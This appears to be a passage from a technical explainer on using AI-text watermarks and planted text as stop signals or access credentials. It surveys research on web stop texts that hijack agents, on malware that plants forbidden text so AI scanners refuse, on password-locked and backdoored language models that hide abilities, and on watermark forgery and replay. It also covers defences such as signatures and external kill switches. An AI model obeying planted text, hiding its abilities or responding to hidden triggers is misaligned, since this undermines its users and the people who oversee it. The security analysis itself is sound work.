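The test string was fixed and public, not a watermark. It gave no information about where a text came from, and software could recognise it by comparing characters. A system that stopped on a keyed watermark would still have several of the same weaknesses, and some new ones.

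| | Test string | Keyed watermark used as a stop signal |
|---|---|---|
| How an attacker gets it | Copies it from the documentation | Copies text from the watermarked model |
| How it reaches the system | Any page, file or log that the system reads | The same, but it takes a passage instead of a line |
| How long it lasts | Until someone removes it from the history | The same, if the system checks the history again |
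| Accidental stops | Almost none, except when people discuss the string | False positives and ordinary AI-assisted writing |
| How a victim can filter it out | A simple text search | A detector, or rewriting the incoming text |
| How someone can disable it | Anthropic changes Claude once | Each developer changes their own system |

The test string ended in 64 hexadecimal digits, so the chance of someone typing it by accident was effectively zero. A watermark used as a stop signal will inevitably cause some accidental stops.

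A watermark would also be harder to diagnose. TomWikiAssist's operator took half a day to find a string that was visible on the page. A watermarked message looks like any other, so an operator without the detector could reread it and find nothing wrong.

### Stop text on web pages

A website can also try to stop an agent with ordinary language. In *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent*, Lee and Park (2025) proposed this as a defence against agents that collect personal data, write divisive comments or look for security holes. The site owner hides a passage in the page's code, where human visitors don't see it but an agent does. The passage is meant to set off the agent's safety training, so that the agent refuses its user's request.

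The AutoGuard study compared several kinds of stop text. One is a prompt injection, an instruction to refuse that is disguised as a system message and planted in material the model reads. Another is a legal warning that automated access is prohibited. In AutoGuard, the study's own method, one language model writes the stop text and another judges whether it worked. The first model rewrites the text after two failures against a particular malicious request, and moves on to the next request after three successes.

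In the original version of the paper, from November 2025, AutoGuard stopped a GPT-4o agent from collecting personal data in 89% of runs. The legal warning succeeded in 6% and the fake system message in 1%. AutoGuard's success varied greatly between models and tasks. It stopped GPT-4.1 every time, but it stopped GPT-5 from writing divisive comments in only 14% of runs. In tests of OpenAI's commercial ChatGPT agent, with ten runs per task, AutoGuard's success rate was between 10% and 40%. The agent sometimes treated the stop text as an attack and asked its user whether to continue.

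A later revision introduced KILLBENCH, a larger test with eight kinds of harmful task, and added a fourth stop text, a meaningless string computed with a method called GCG to make a small Llama model refuse. Every method used a single fixed text, which always appeared on the second page the agent visited. A run counted as a success if the agent refused within one step after the text became visible and didn't resume the task. The percentages below leave out runs in which the agent refused the harmful request from the start.

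| Stop text | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 35B | Average of all 13 set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake system message | 89.4% | 96.6% | 20.4% | 44.9% | 46.3% |
| AutoGuard | 74.4% | 82.8% | 22.4% | 47.8% | 47.1% |
| Legal warning | 27.9% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 14.1% | 22.6% |
| Computed string | 5.0% | 11.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

The four middle columns show agents in their default configuration. The average also covers agents that process images, agents with a bypass instruction in their system prompt, and one model with its safety restrictions removed. Across this broader set, AutoGuard did barely better than the fake system message.

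The bypass instruction cut the success rate of the fake system message on Grok from 89.4% to 6.3%, and that of AutoGuard from 74.4% to 32.3%. A criminal who knows about stop texts can therefore remove most of their effect by changing the agent's instructions.

Of the four stop texts, the computed string is the most like a watermark, because it has no meaning that a model could interpret. It was also the least effective. Lee and Park computed it for a Llama model, but even on that model, in the same context and on the same kinds of task they had used to compute it, it stopped only 14% of runs. On a Qwen model it stopped 3%. Lee and Park conclude that the other stop texts work better because models can interpret them. A watermark is therefore unlikely to stop a model that has no detector and hasn't learned to react to it.

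### Stopping legitimate agents

The stop texts in KILLBENCH barely distinguish malicious agents from legitimate ones. The legal warning applies to all automated visitors. The AutoGuard text instructs the model to refuse every task, including summaries and translations, whatever the user's purpose. A legitimate agent that obeyed either text would also stop.

A site owner may want to keep out every AI agent, but many sites also publish text from strangers. A seller could put a stop text in a review of a competitor's product so that customers' shopping agents stop when they reach the page. This is the same attack as leaving the Claude test string on a talk page, except that it depends on how the model responds to the wording.

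Criminals have a reason to learn about stop texts and instruct their agents to bypass them, while someone who uses an agent to compare prices has probably never heard of them. A deployed stop text could therefore stop more legitimate agents than malicious ones, although nobody has measured this on real websites.

A watermark would be no better for distinguishing the two, because it is evidence about which model wrote the text, not about what the agent reading it is trying to do.

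### How often a system would stop by mistake

Even a very accurate detector will sometimes stop a system when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a company checks 50 million unmarked texts a day and its detector has a false positive rate of one in a million. The expected number of wrongful stops is

50,000,000 × 0.000001 = 50 a day,

or about 18,000 a year. At the rate of 3 in 100,000 from the earlier green-list example, there would be 1,500 a day.

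A single agent's risk of a wrongful stop grows with the number of texts it reads. An agent that checks 1,000 unmarked texts during a long task has about a 0.1% chance of a wrongful stop at the lower rate and about a 3% chance at the higher one. These figures assume that errors are independent, but errors on repetitive or closely related texts may be correlated.

Confirming that a detector makes so few errors is also difficult. A developer who tested three million unmarked texts without a false positive could be only about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. In the DITTO experiments described earlier, a detector with a nominal false positive rate of 0.1% flagged between 1% and 10% of ordinary text from the attacking models. If the true rate here were also 10 to 100 times the nominal one, 50 wrongful stops a day would become 500 to 5,000.

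But correct detections of harmless text would probably cause more unwanted stops than false positives. If 1% of those 50 million texts carried a real watermark because people had used Claude to translate or tidy them, a perfect detector would stop the system 500,000 times a day, which is 10,000 times the number of false positives.

A stricter threshold would hardly reduce this number. For a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary on the green list, a false positive rate of one in a million requires about 134 green tokens instead of 129. Watermarked passages in the original green-list experiments averaged about 160 green tokens, so most harmless watermarked passages would still trigger the rule, as would most passages copied by an attacker.

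### Halting or flagging for review

A developer can avoid many of these problems by having the system flag watermarked content for human review instead of halting. If each review takes five minutes, one person could check 50 false positives in about four hours. Checking 500,000 genuine but harmless watermarks a day would take more than 5,000 people. Review is therefore practical only if watermarks are rare in what the system reads, or if the system flags them only alongside other evidence.

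The greatest danger comes from a system that treats a halt as a successful check. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a malicious software package that exploited this in June 2026, after Anthropic had patched the test string. The file began with text about weapons, unrelated to the malicious code further down, to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file. The package would pass a scanner programmed to treat "no answer" as "nothing found".

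Cohen, who works at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's safety filters blocked the analysis in every set-up he tried. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model all read the whole file and identified the malware. In some blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code before the filter deleted its answer.

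Conventional security tools don't have this weakness. Researchers at the security company Socket, who found a similar trick in a related wave of malware, called it "not a magical bypass against static detection", as quoted by SC Media. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) includes the same caveat. The trick works mainly when the AI model is the first check and nothing else examines the file after a refusal.

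Cohen recommends sending a refused file to conventional analysis, an isolated test environment or a person. Olejnik suggests recording the result as "assessment incomplete" and keeping the items in a batch separate so that one refusal can't stop the rest. These measures would also work for a watermark. A support agent could set aside one watermarked message, note the reason and carry on with the others, so the attacker would block only their own message.

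Cohen also advises treating the planted text as evidence of an attack, since there is no reason for it to be in a legitimate software package. That advice doesn't apply to watermarks, because many harmless documents contain them.

Another option is to continue with a more limited system. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 when its safeguards flagged requests related to developing frontier language models. After critics objected to the company downgrading requests without telling users, it made the switch to the older Opus 4.8 model visible. API requests would also return a reason for the refusal. Similarly, an agent that detects a watermark could keep reading and answering messages but ask for approval before spending money or deleting a file.

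Even with flagging, an attacker who can copy watermarked text can send thousands of messages and fill the review queue, which delays the legitimate ones. Frichette recommends alerting staff when refusals suddenly increase, and a similar alert for watermarked messages would help. The developer could also limit how many flagged messages each account can add to the queue, although an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

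## Forged credentials: the access-unlocking scenario

A watermark could also make a system allow things it normally wouldn't. A medical chatbot might discuss drug doses only when a request carries a certain mark, or a company might skip its fraud checks on documents with a partner's watermark. The mark would then serve as a *credential*, or proof of permission, and anyone who could reproduce it would get the same access.

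No published system appears to use a content watermark to unlock access. The closest comparison is with language models that researchers have trained to withhold abilities or information until a secret phrase appears in the prompt. These locks are backdoors, with the phrase as the trigger.

### Training two behaviours into one model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such locks for a different purpose. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and a model that hides an ability could pass. To find out whether testers could uncover hidden abilities, the team hid some on purpose. They trained each model on two sets of examples:

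- ordinary prompts, paired with answers from a much weaker model
- prompts with a password before and after the question, paired with good answers.

The trained model wrote good code when the prompt contained the password and otherwise imitated a poor programmer. The team also locked the ability to do mathematics, answer multiple-choice questions and explain errors in code, using models with about 7 billion parameters.

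Greenblatt and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the password with a difference in how the questions and answers were formatted, so the trigger didn't have to be a phrase. Like that formatting, a watermark is spread through a text, but it is far harder for a model to recognise.

Further training often brought back the hidden ability without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough, and training on one subject could unlock others, even those with different passwords. Without demonstrations, the team could often restore the ability by rewarding correct answers if the locked model sometimes produced them. A lock like this offers little protection against someone who can fine-tune the model. Greenblatt and colleagues also made no special effort to protect the lock against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

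Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, used a similar method for access control. Their key is a string of ten random tokens that authorised users put in the system prompt. For each protected question, the training data contains a detailed answer and a refusal. Training favours the answer if the key is present and the refusal if it is absent. The model learns by minimising

loss = −log σ(β · [s(favoured) − s(other)])

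Here s is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. Both s values start at 0, so the loss starts at −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the favoured response and halves that of the other, the difference between the s values is log 4 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to about 0.22. Because the favoured response changes with the key, the model can achieve a low loss in both situations only by responding to the key.

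### Four locks and their keys

Liu and colleagues locked medical advice, based on about 7,300 exchanges from an online forum, and facts about invented authors. They first taught the models the facts, then locked those about 10% of these invented authors.

In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) consider a company that fine-tunes a commercial model and worries that someone will steal its API key, the code that gives its software access to the model. Their lock requires each request to start with a wake phrase, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". They added the phrase to 90% of the training questions and kept the correct answers. For the other 10%, they left out the phrase and changed the answers to "Sorry, I don't know." This reverses ordinary poisoning, in which the examples with the trigger have the wrong answers.

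In two newer designs, the service can supply the key instead of the user. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) gives a model separate keys for general questions, coding and mathematics. Software scrambles the numbers that the model passes to its final layer, and the correct key restores them. In normal operation, however, the service responds to a request without a key by returning a "blocked" marker without running the model, so much of the protection comes from ordinary software around the model.

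In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four uses of backdoors they consider beneficial, including access control. The model's owner puts a trigger in the system prompt, where users can't see it, and the model then gives medical answers that begin with "MED_ACCESS: GRANTED". Without the trigger, it gives a disclaimer or refers the user elsewhere. The training set had only 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without.

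The table shows how often each lock opened. The studies define success differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Lock | Models | Right key | No key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM, medical advice | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B | 100% | Under 1% | 0% with random keys |
| SudoLM, invented authors | The same three | Not reported separately | About 1–17% | 0% with random keys |
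| Identity Lock | Six open models | 84–100% | 0–14% | 0–100%, depending on the phrase |
| Identity Lock | GPT-4o mini | 98–99% | 1% on exam questions, 19% on medical dialogue | Not reported |
| K-OTG | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91–96% | Blocked | At most 10% |
| Backdoor4Good, access control | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 2 13B | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Backdoor4Good, access control | Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 0% | Not reported |

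The "no key" figures for SudoLM are calculated from the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report. Their test on the invented authors seems to have consisted of 4,000 requests that the model should answer and 400 that it should refuse because they asked about protected authors without the key. With a recall of 97.43%, the smaller Llama 2 model answered 3,897 of the 4,000. Its precision means that those were 98.26% of all its answers, so it must also have answered about 69 of the 400. The same calculation gives 43 for Llama 3 and 5 for the larger Llama 2. Liu and colleagues say simply that the models refuse without the key.

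### Wrong keys and stolen keys

Liu and colleagues tried ten random keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens) and report that the models refused every protected question. This is hard to reconcile with the leaks above, since a model that answers some protected questions with no key would probably answer some with a wrong one. The researchers also conclude that only an exact match unlocks the protected answers. But a random key differs from the real one in almost every token, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone gets nine of ten tokens right.

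Su and colleagues tested closer guesses, and some of them worked. When they locked a model with the ordinary word "Vivid", the words "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each opened the lock for more than 99% of questions. The unrelated words "Echo" and "Spark" opened it 17% and 33% of the time. Neither word opened a model locked with the invented name "SylphicMind". The similar names "AiryIntellect" and "SpiritConsciousness" almost never opened that model, but "EtherealMind" did so 99.8% of the time.

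These models had evidently learned roughly what the phrase looks like or means, instead of learning to compare it character by character as ordinary password software would. Anything close enough could therefore unlock them. A model that had learned to trust a watermark might likewise accept a crude forgery.

Khan tested genuine keys that belonged to another role, such as the coding key on a mathematics question. These rarely worked, although the test samples were small. The scrambling changes with every request, which makes it harder to reverse. But the key stays the same, so someone who copies it can reuse it.

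None of the four studies reports a test with a stolen key, but one would work, because the correct key works for anyone who has it. Su and colleagues argue that their lock would still hinder a thief, who would have to use the owner's chosen name in every request and so could not run a rival service. This is a weak obstacle, because the thief's software could add the name to each request without customers seeing it.

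### Accounts instead of passwords

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) argues that passwords are a poor way to sell access to a model's features. Customers can share a password, and outsiders might guess it or extract it from the model. Adding a feature or a customer may also require more training, which can damage earlier locks. In the paper's test, a model with password locks on both mathematics and database queries still solved 35% of the mathematics problems, compared with 40% before locking.

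Their alternative, Locket, has no secret phrase. The provider already knows which customer is logged in and what they have paid for. When a session starts, the service attaches an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for each feature the customer hasn't bought. Each adapter makes the model refuse one kind of request. The effects of several active adapters can add up until the model refuses everything, so Locket limits their combined strength.

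He et al. tested Locket on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four features: mathematics, database queries, summaries and general knowledge. The models scored zero on every locked feature, and their scores on unlocked features fell by no more than 7%. Jailbreaks got past Locket at most 5% of the time, but they got past a password lock that the team built for comparison between 12% and 97% of the time. The jailbreak figures count any reply without a refusal word such as "sorry" as a success, so some of the successful attacks may have produced useless answers.

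The comparison doesn't show that accounts resist jailbreaks better than passwords. He and colleagues disturbed the model's internal activity while training the Locket adapters to keep refusing, but they gave the password lock no such training. In their review of earlier work, they describe one password lock with additional protective training as able to withstand jailbreaks.

The advantage of accounts is that a provider can cancel a leaked API key without changing the model, while replacing a phrase that a model has learned requires more training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of SudoLM, whose key is fixed. Accounts do not stop credentials from being shared or leaked, however. Locket has no password to share, so He and colleagues argue that it prevents credential sharing, but they did not test this, and customers can still share their logins. Su and colleagues assume that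 API keys leak.

### When a secret trigger is enough

Developers have good reasons to build access control into the model itself. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who needs information about prescription drugs that a model would refuse to give the public. A company could train and maintain separate models for doctors and for everyone else. It could also filter the answers of a single model, but the filter might block an entire answer that mixes public and restricted information. A model that responds to a key can withhold only the restricted part from users without the key.

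Li, Zhao and colleagues add that such locks take little training. Each model took two and a half to four minutes to train, and as few as 10 to 20 examples with the trigger were enough for two of the four models. They see triggers as a simple way for a developer to change a model's behaviour for different users or tasks.

The paper's argument is strongest when the trigger stays in the system prompt and users can't read or change it. The application's login system then decides who gets access, and the trigger passes that decision on to the model. But the paper also suggests using phrases such as "AdminMode:" as implicit credentials. These are easy to guess, so anyone could gain access if the model accepted them in a user's message.

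The lock can also weaken without an attack. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that further training sometimes made models less responsive to their triggers. Gemma's access lock became much less reliable when the model also had to respond to three other triggers. An honest user would then lose access that they should have.

A lock of this kind can therefore work if its key is hard to guess, only trusted software can present it, and nobody else can fine-tune the model, though jailbreaks need a separate defence. A watermark doesn't meet the second condition, because outsiders supply the content that carries it.

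### A watermark as the credential

The owner of a password can keep it private by showing it only to the system that checks it. A provider can keep its watermark key secret, but it puts the watermark itself into everything the model writes. Anyone who has the text can therefore copy the watermark along with it, even without the key needed to read it.

An attacker who copies a watermarked document can misuse the credential without learning the watermark key. Better protection for the key makes forgery harder but has no effect on copying. A stricter detection threshold doesn't stop copying either, because a copy gets exactly the same score as the original. It would mainly reject more genuine documents that are short or edited.

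A watermark is also far easier to match by chance than a good password. A password of ten random tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷ possible values. A green-list detector with a threshold of z = 4 accepts about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages, so someone submitting different pieces of ordinary writing could expect one to pass after about 33,000 attempts. Limiting attempts would help, but it would not stop someone who already had a marked text.

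Replacing the credential after a leak would also be difficult. The provider could change the watermark key, but the detector would then reject every legitimate document with the old watermark. If the detector kept accepting the old key to keep those documents valid, it would accept the attacker's copies too.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, an insurer automatically pays car repair claims of up to £2,000 if the damage report carries the watermark of a partner's inspection model. The insurer trusts these reports because the model writes a report only after analysing photographs of the car. Reports without the watermark go to an employee. Customers enter their name and bank details on a separate form and attach the report.

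Suppose the partner uses a green-list watermark with a threshold of z = 4. As in the earlier example, a typical report has 200 tokens, 140 of them green, so its z-score is about 5.66.

In a replay attack, someone who has seen a genuine report for £600 attaches it to a new form with their own bank details. If the insurer doesn't notice that it has already paid for the repair, the attacker gains £600. They can't change the amount, the date or the car, because those are in the report. A garage employee who sees many reports could do this with each of them.

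With piggyback editing, the attacker changes the car, the date and the cost. If this replaces 12 tokens, the expected score falls only to about 4.98, so the report will probably still pass. The attacker can then claim up to £2,000 for a car the model has never examined, and a search for exact duplicates won't find the original. But reports made from one original will resemble each other, so a more careful comparison might expose them.

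With full forgery, the attacker can write any number of different reports about damage that never happened. At the 80% success rate that Jovanović and colleagues measured on their main research target, ten forged claims for £1,800 each would produce about eight automatic payments, worth £14,400 in total. The other two claims would go to an employee, who might become suspicious. The attacker would first need to collect thousands of marked samples, and the success rate against a real product could be much lower.

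If the partner used the same watermark key for a public chatbot, it might be easier for the attacker to ask the chatbot to write or translate an invented report. The report would carry a genuine watermark, although no model had looked at any photographs.

The insurer needs to know whether the partner inspected this car for this claim, and how much the repair should cost. The watermark is only evidence that the partner's model chose most of the words. A digital signature covering the claim number, the car and the amount would be much closer to what the insurer needs, because an attacker couldn't change those details or reuse the report for another claim.

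## Making a watermark harder to forge and less useful to copy

The insurer's partner could make its watermark harder to forge, and the insurer could change what its software does when it finds one. Changes to the watermark mainly help against forgery, though some also expose piggyback edits. None of those described here stops replay, because the copied text is identical to the original.

### Choosing a key at random

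Forgers can learn a watermark from samples because every sample follows the same hidden rules. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the provider several keys. The software picks one at random for each response and adds the watermark in the usual way. The detector tests a text against every key and accepts it only if exactly one key matches.

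If a provider uses four keys and a forger collects 10,000 responses, each key marks about 2,500 of them, but the forger can't tell which. The forger's counts therefore blend four sets of green lists, and the forged text tends to have too many green tokens under all four keys. If the forger strengthens the watermark until the text passes the threshold under one key, it is likely to pass under the others too.

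Under two assumptions, the forger's chance of success has an upper limit. If each of r keys has the same probability p of detecting the forgery, and the results are independent, the chance that exactly one key does so is

r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1)

With four keys and p = 0.8, this is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 2.6%. A forger would do better with a weaker watermark, up to a maximum of 42% at p = 1/4. Extra keys reduce this maximum only slightly, from 50% with two keys towards 37% with very many. More samples don't raise it if the forger can't sort them by key. Aremu and colleagues stress that the limit is conditional, since a real forgery might not meet either assumption.

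In the experiments, forgers learned from 10,000 samples. A forgery counted as successful only if the detector accepted it and its content was harmful. The ranges below cover two sets of harmful requests.

| Watermark | Success with one key | Success with four keys |
|---|---|---|
| Basic green list | 75–80% | 20–23% |
| Green list with red tokens banned | 85–87% | 15–18% |
| SelfHash | 67–75% | 23–26% |
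| Unigram | 64–77% | 16% |

A forger who instead fine-tuned a model on the samples succeeded 74–82% of the time when the watermark used one key and 1–6% when it used four. Mixing the keys accounts for only part of these drops. In a test with a larger provider model, 45–51% of forgeries would have succeeded if the detector had accepted any of the four keys, compared with 18–21% under the rule that exactly one key must match.

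A detector that tries four keys instead of one has four chances of a false positive, so each test has to be stricter. Keeping the overall rate at 1%, as in these experiments, limits each key to a rate of about 0.25%. With four keys the detector rejected 3% of genuine text, and the higher threshold also makes the watermark less tolerant of edits. A filter that screens millions of texts would need a rate far below 1%, and so an even higher threshold.

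The defence weakens if the forger can sort the samples by key. Aremu and colleagues tested forgers who grouped similar responses without knowing which key had produced them. With 5,000 samples per key, these forgers succeeded 50–62% of the time against Unigram. Against SelfHash, they succeeded 38–45% of the time if they knew the scheme and at most 1% if they didn't. At that rate, four keys require 20,000 samples, fewer than the 30,000 queries that cost $42 in the original stealing attack.

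The same idea reduced the success rate of one attack on Tree-Ring image watermarks from 100% to 2%. That attack averages many marked images, which mixes the keys. The imprinting attack described earlier needs only one marked image, so it copies only one key. Aremu and colleagues didn't test the imprinting attack, but the exactly-one rule gives no obvious protection against it.

Replay and most piggyback edits also pass, since a genuine text carries one key even after a few edits. The rule can also create a new trigger. If a downstream system halts when it finds several keys, an attacker can trigger the halt by pasting two genuine responses together. With four keys, there is a 75% chance that the two responses have different keys. Honest users combine responses too, so Aremu and colleagues recommend that the detector flag such text for review instead of calling it a forgery.

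The rule is part of the detector. A model that has learned to react to the watermark doesn't apply the rule, so a forgery with traces of all four keys might still trigger a backdoor.

### Traces in forged text

A provider with a single key may still be able to tell a forgery from genuine output. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, start from the fact that a forger can learn the green lists only for word sequences that appear in the collected samples. The provider's software can compute all the lists from the key.

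The earlier passage had 200 tokens, 140 of them green. If half the tokens belong to common word sequences and half to rare ones, a forgery might have 90 green tokens in the common sequences but only 50 in the rare ones, where the forger is guessing. Genuine text would have about 70 in each group. Both passages have z ≈ 5.66, so the ordinary detector treats them alike.

The test by Gloaguen and colleagues scores each token by how often its sequence appears in a large collection of web text, then measures whether higher-scoring tokens are more often green. Genuine text can show some correlation too, because the watermark has little effect in stock phrases, where the model has little choice of words. To allow for this, the provider uses its own model to generate a watermarked continuation of the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, then compares the correlations in the two texts. This version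 of the test requires both the key and the model.

The table shows the share of forgeries that the test caught when it was set to call 1% of genuine watermarked texts forged.

| Forging method | Context used by the watermark | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark stealing | One token | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Watermark stealing | Two tokens | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
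| Watermark stealing | Three tokens | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on samples | One token | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on samples | Two tokens | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Three thousand tokens is about 2,250 words, much longer than most emails. Gloaguen and colleagues reached this length by joining shorter texts from the same source. The test would therefore be much more useful to a provider investigating a large batch of fakes than to an agent deciding about one message.

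Gloaguen and colleagues also warn that a forger who adapts while learning the lists might avoid leaving these traces. The test covers only forgers who learn from samples. It gave no more false alarms than expected on genuine text that people had edited. This protects honest editors but suggests that the test would also miss piggyback edits. Replayed text contains no traces of forgery for the test to detect.

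### Edits that change the meaning

Piggyback edits work because the detector doesn't measure what the text means. A watermark that survives a careful paraphrase of a damage report will also survive the deletion of "not" from "not safe to drive". Making the watermark more fragile would help only if the provider accepted that ordinary proofreading could remove it.

*DualGuard* is designed to make the watermark depend on the text's meaning. A trained network produces two watermark patterns from the preceding text. The patterns are nearly identical if that text is harmless and differ if it is malicious. The detector recomputes both patterns, and a large difference suggests that the text has become malicious.

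The provider also needs to know whether its own model wrote the malicious part. The software normally uses the standard pattern but switches to the second one if the output turns malicious. If a malicious passage contains few of the tokens that the second pattern favours, somebody probably altered it.

The paper reports results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. DualGuard averaged 0.93 across two language models and two collections of text. Nine other watermarks averaged about 0.5, which is unsurprising because their designers didn't build them to detect such edits.

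Despite an average AUC of 0.93, the detector still missed many attacks at useful thresholds. When it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless texts, it caught between 26% and 78% of the attacks. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught between 66% and 87%. Telling whether the model or an editor had produced the malicious text was harder, with an average AUC of 0.87.

The tests counted an edit as an attack only if a separate classifier judged the result malicious. Many useful attacks would look harmless to such a classifier because they don't make the text more hostile in tone. Examples include changing £600 to £1,800 in a repair report and politely instructing someone to forward an invoice to a new address. DualGuard may therefore miss the edits most likely to fool an insurer or an agent. It also doesn't address replay, because a copied text has no edits to find.

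### Signatures that tolerate small changes

A *digital signature* is a short code that someone computes from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. Earlier designs for unforgeable watermarks hid a signature of one part of a text in the wording of the next part. This prevented forgery, but one small edit to the signed part could destroy the watermark.

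*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) resolves this conflict by changing what counts as a forgery. Under its definition, a watermark is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power can produce a text that the detector accepts but that is far from every response the attacker has obtained from the model. The attacker may request as many responses as they like. A lightly edited response is close to the original, so it doesn't count as a forgery.

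Their scheme works in blocks:

1. The model writes the first block normally.
2. The software computes a special hash of that block. With this kind of hash, a verifier can tell whether two blocks are close without having the original.
3. The software signs the hash with an ordinary digital signature.
4. It hides the hash and the signature in the wording of the second block, then signs the second block and hides the result in the third, and so on.

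To check a text, the detector extracts the hidden data from each block. It verifies the signature and uses the hash to test whether the preceding block is close enough to the one the software signed. One version of the scheme can also reconstruct the original wording, so a verifier could discover that a figure in an altered report was originally £600.

The guarantee assumes that standard signatures are secure and that finding two inputs with the same hash is practically impossible. Hiding the data also requires a model with plenty of choice about its words, which favours prose over code. A text counts as "close" if the attacker has substituted only a limited share of the bits that represent it. Inserting or deleting a word can shift everything after it, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses many ways of editing a text. The paper gives proofs but no experiments on a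 working language model.

Piggyback editing may still be possible for two reasons. The guarantee of closeness doesn't cover the final block, because no later block carries its signature. The detector also accepts a whole document if one sufficiently long passage passes, so that it can recognise, for example, a copied section in a student's essay. An attacker could therefore put a malicious instruction before or after a genuine passage. The recovered text would show which part the model wrote, but this would help only systems that checked it.

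The scheme therefore stops an attacker from writing watermarked text from scratch, provided the assumptions hold. It limits piggyback editing and can expose it, but an attacker can still make small changes with large consequences. It has no effect on replay, because the detector has to accept any text close enough to a genuine response and can't reject an exact copy without also rejecting the original.

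Images are harder to protect this way because the designer needs a reliable measure of whether two pictures look alike. Lin and colleagues discuss an earlier scheme that compared images with neural networks. Its designers found that an attacker could easily make two very different pictures that the networks rated as similar. Hashes that compare pixel values directly might avoid this problem, but Lin and colleagues say current versions may be impractical.

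### Preventing replay

To stop replay, a verifier has to distinguish two identical reports that arrive in different circumstances. A signed message can do this if the signature covers the circumstances as well as the content. The insurer could use the following procedure:

1. When a customer opens a claim, the insurer sends the partner the claim number and a new random number that it will accept only once.
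2. The partner inspects the car and writes a message containing the findings, the cost, the claim number, the insurer's name, an expiry time and the random number.
3. The partner signs the whole message.
4. The insurer checks the signature, its own name, the claim number and the time. It also checks that it issued the random number for this claim and hasn't accepted it before.
5. The insurer records the number as used and pays the claim.

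A garage employee who copied the message could no longer attach it to another claim. A different insurer would reject it because it names the original insurer, and the original insurer would reject a second copy because the random number had already been used. The expiry time limits how long the insurer must store used numbers. Changing £600 to £1,800 would invalidate the signature, so the procedure also stops piggyback editing.

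A signature protects the insurer only if the partner keeps its signing key safe, because an attacker who stole the key could sign anything. If the insurer runs several servers, they need a shared record of used numbers, or an attacker could get the same message accepted twice by sending it to two of them at once. The signature also can't reveal deceptive photographs. For example, a customer who gives the inspection model pictures of another car will get a correctly signed report about the wrong damage.

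A content watermark can't easily do the same job. The green-list watermark carries no message, and its detector only gives a score for whether the watermark is present. Other schemes can hide a message, but a common type of digital signature takes 512 bits and a typical one-use number takes another 128. A 200-token report would have to carry all 640 bits, or more than three per token, and still sound natural. Every bit would also have to survive small edits, such as a corrected comma.

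The provider also rarely knows where a text will go, so it usually can't name the intended recipients in the watermark. Someone may ask a chatbot for a paragraph, keep it for a month and then send it to three people. Some text watermarks carry a customer's identity, but this identifies the account that requested the text, not who should accept it.

A watermark could instead carry a short reference number that points to a record on the provider's server. The record could list the recipient, the expiry time and whether anyone has used the text. But the protection would then come from the server, and an ordinary reference number printed in the report would point to the record more reliably.

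Signed C2PA notes don't prevent replay on their own either. A copy of a file includes its note, and the signature remains valid because the file hasn't changed. The recipient would still need a one-use number or another way to check that the file belongs to the current request.

### Keeping control signals out of the content

A downstream developer can avoid most of these problems by never letting outside text control the system. An operator who wants to stop an agent can send the command over a separate connection that requires a login. Ordinary software then ends the agent's program without any input from the model. Permissions can work the same way, with the login system setting which files the agent may open before the request reaches the model.

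If no written rule connects a watermark to a stop command or a permission, an attacker can't use forging, piggyback editing or replay to activate such a rule. A model could still respond differently to watermarked text because of an association it learned in training, although software outside the model could prevent it from opening a locked file.

Putting commands in the system prompt gives weaker separation. The model reads the system prompt, the user's message and any documents as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to treat them differently, but it can make mistakes. An attacker may also get text into the system prompt if the developer's software copies a customer's name or a document title into it. Software that carries out an important action, such as a payment, should itself check that the action is permitted.

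An operator can't use this kind of external switch on a copy of the model running on someone else's computer, but a built-in trigger like the one Chen proposed might still work there. For an ordinary customer-support agent, though, the external switch is simpler and gives strangers nothing to copy.

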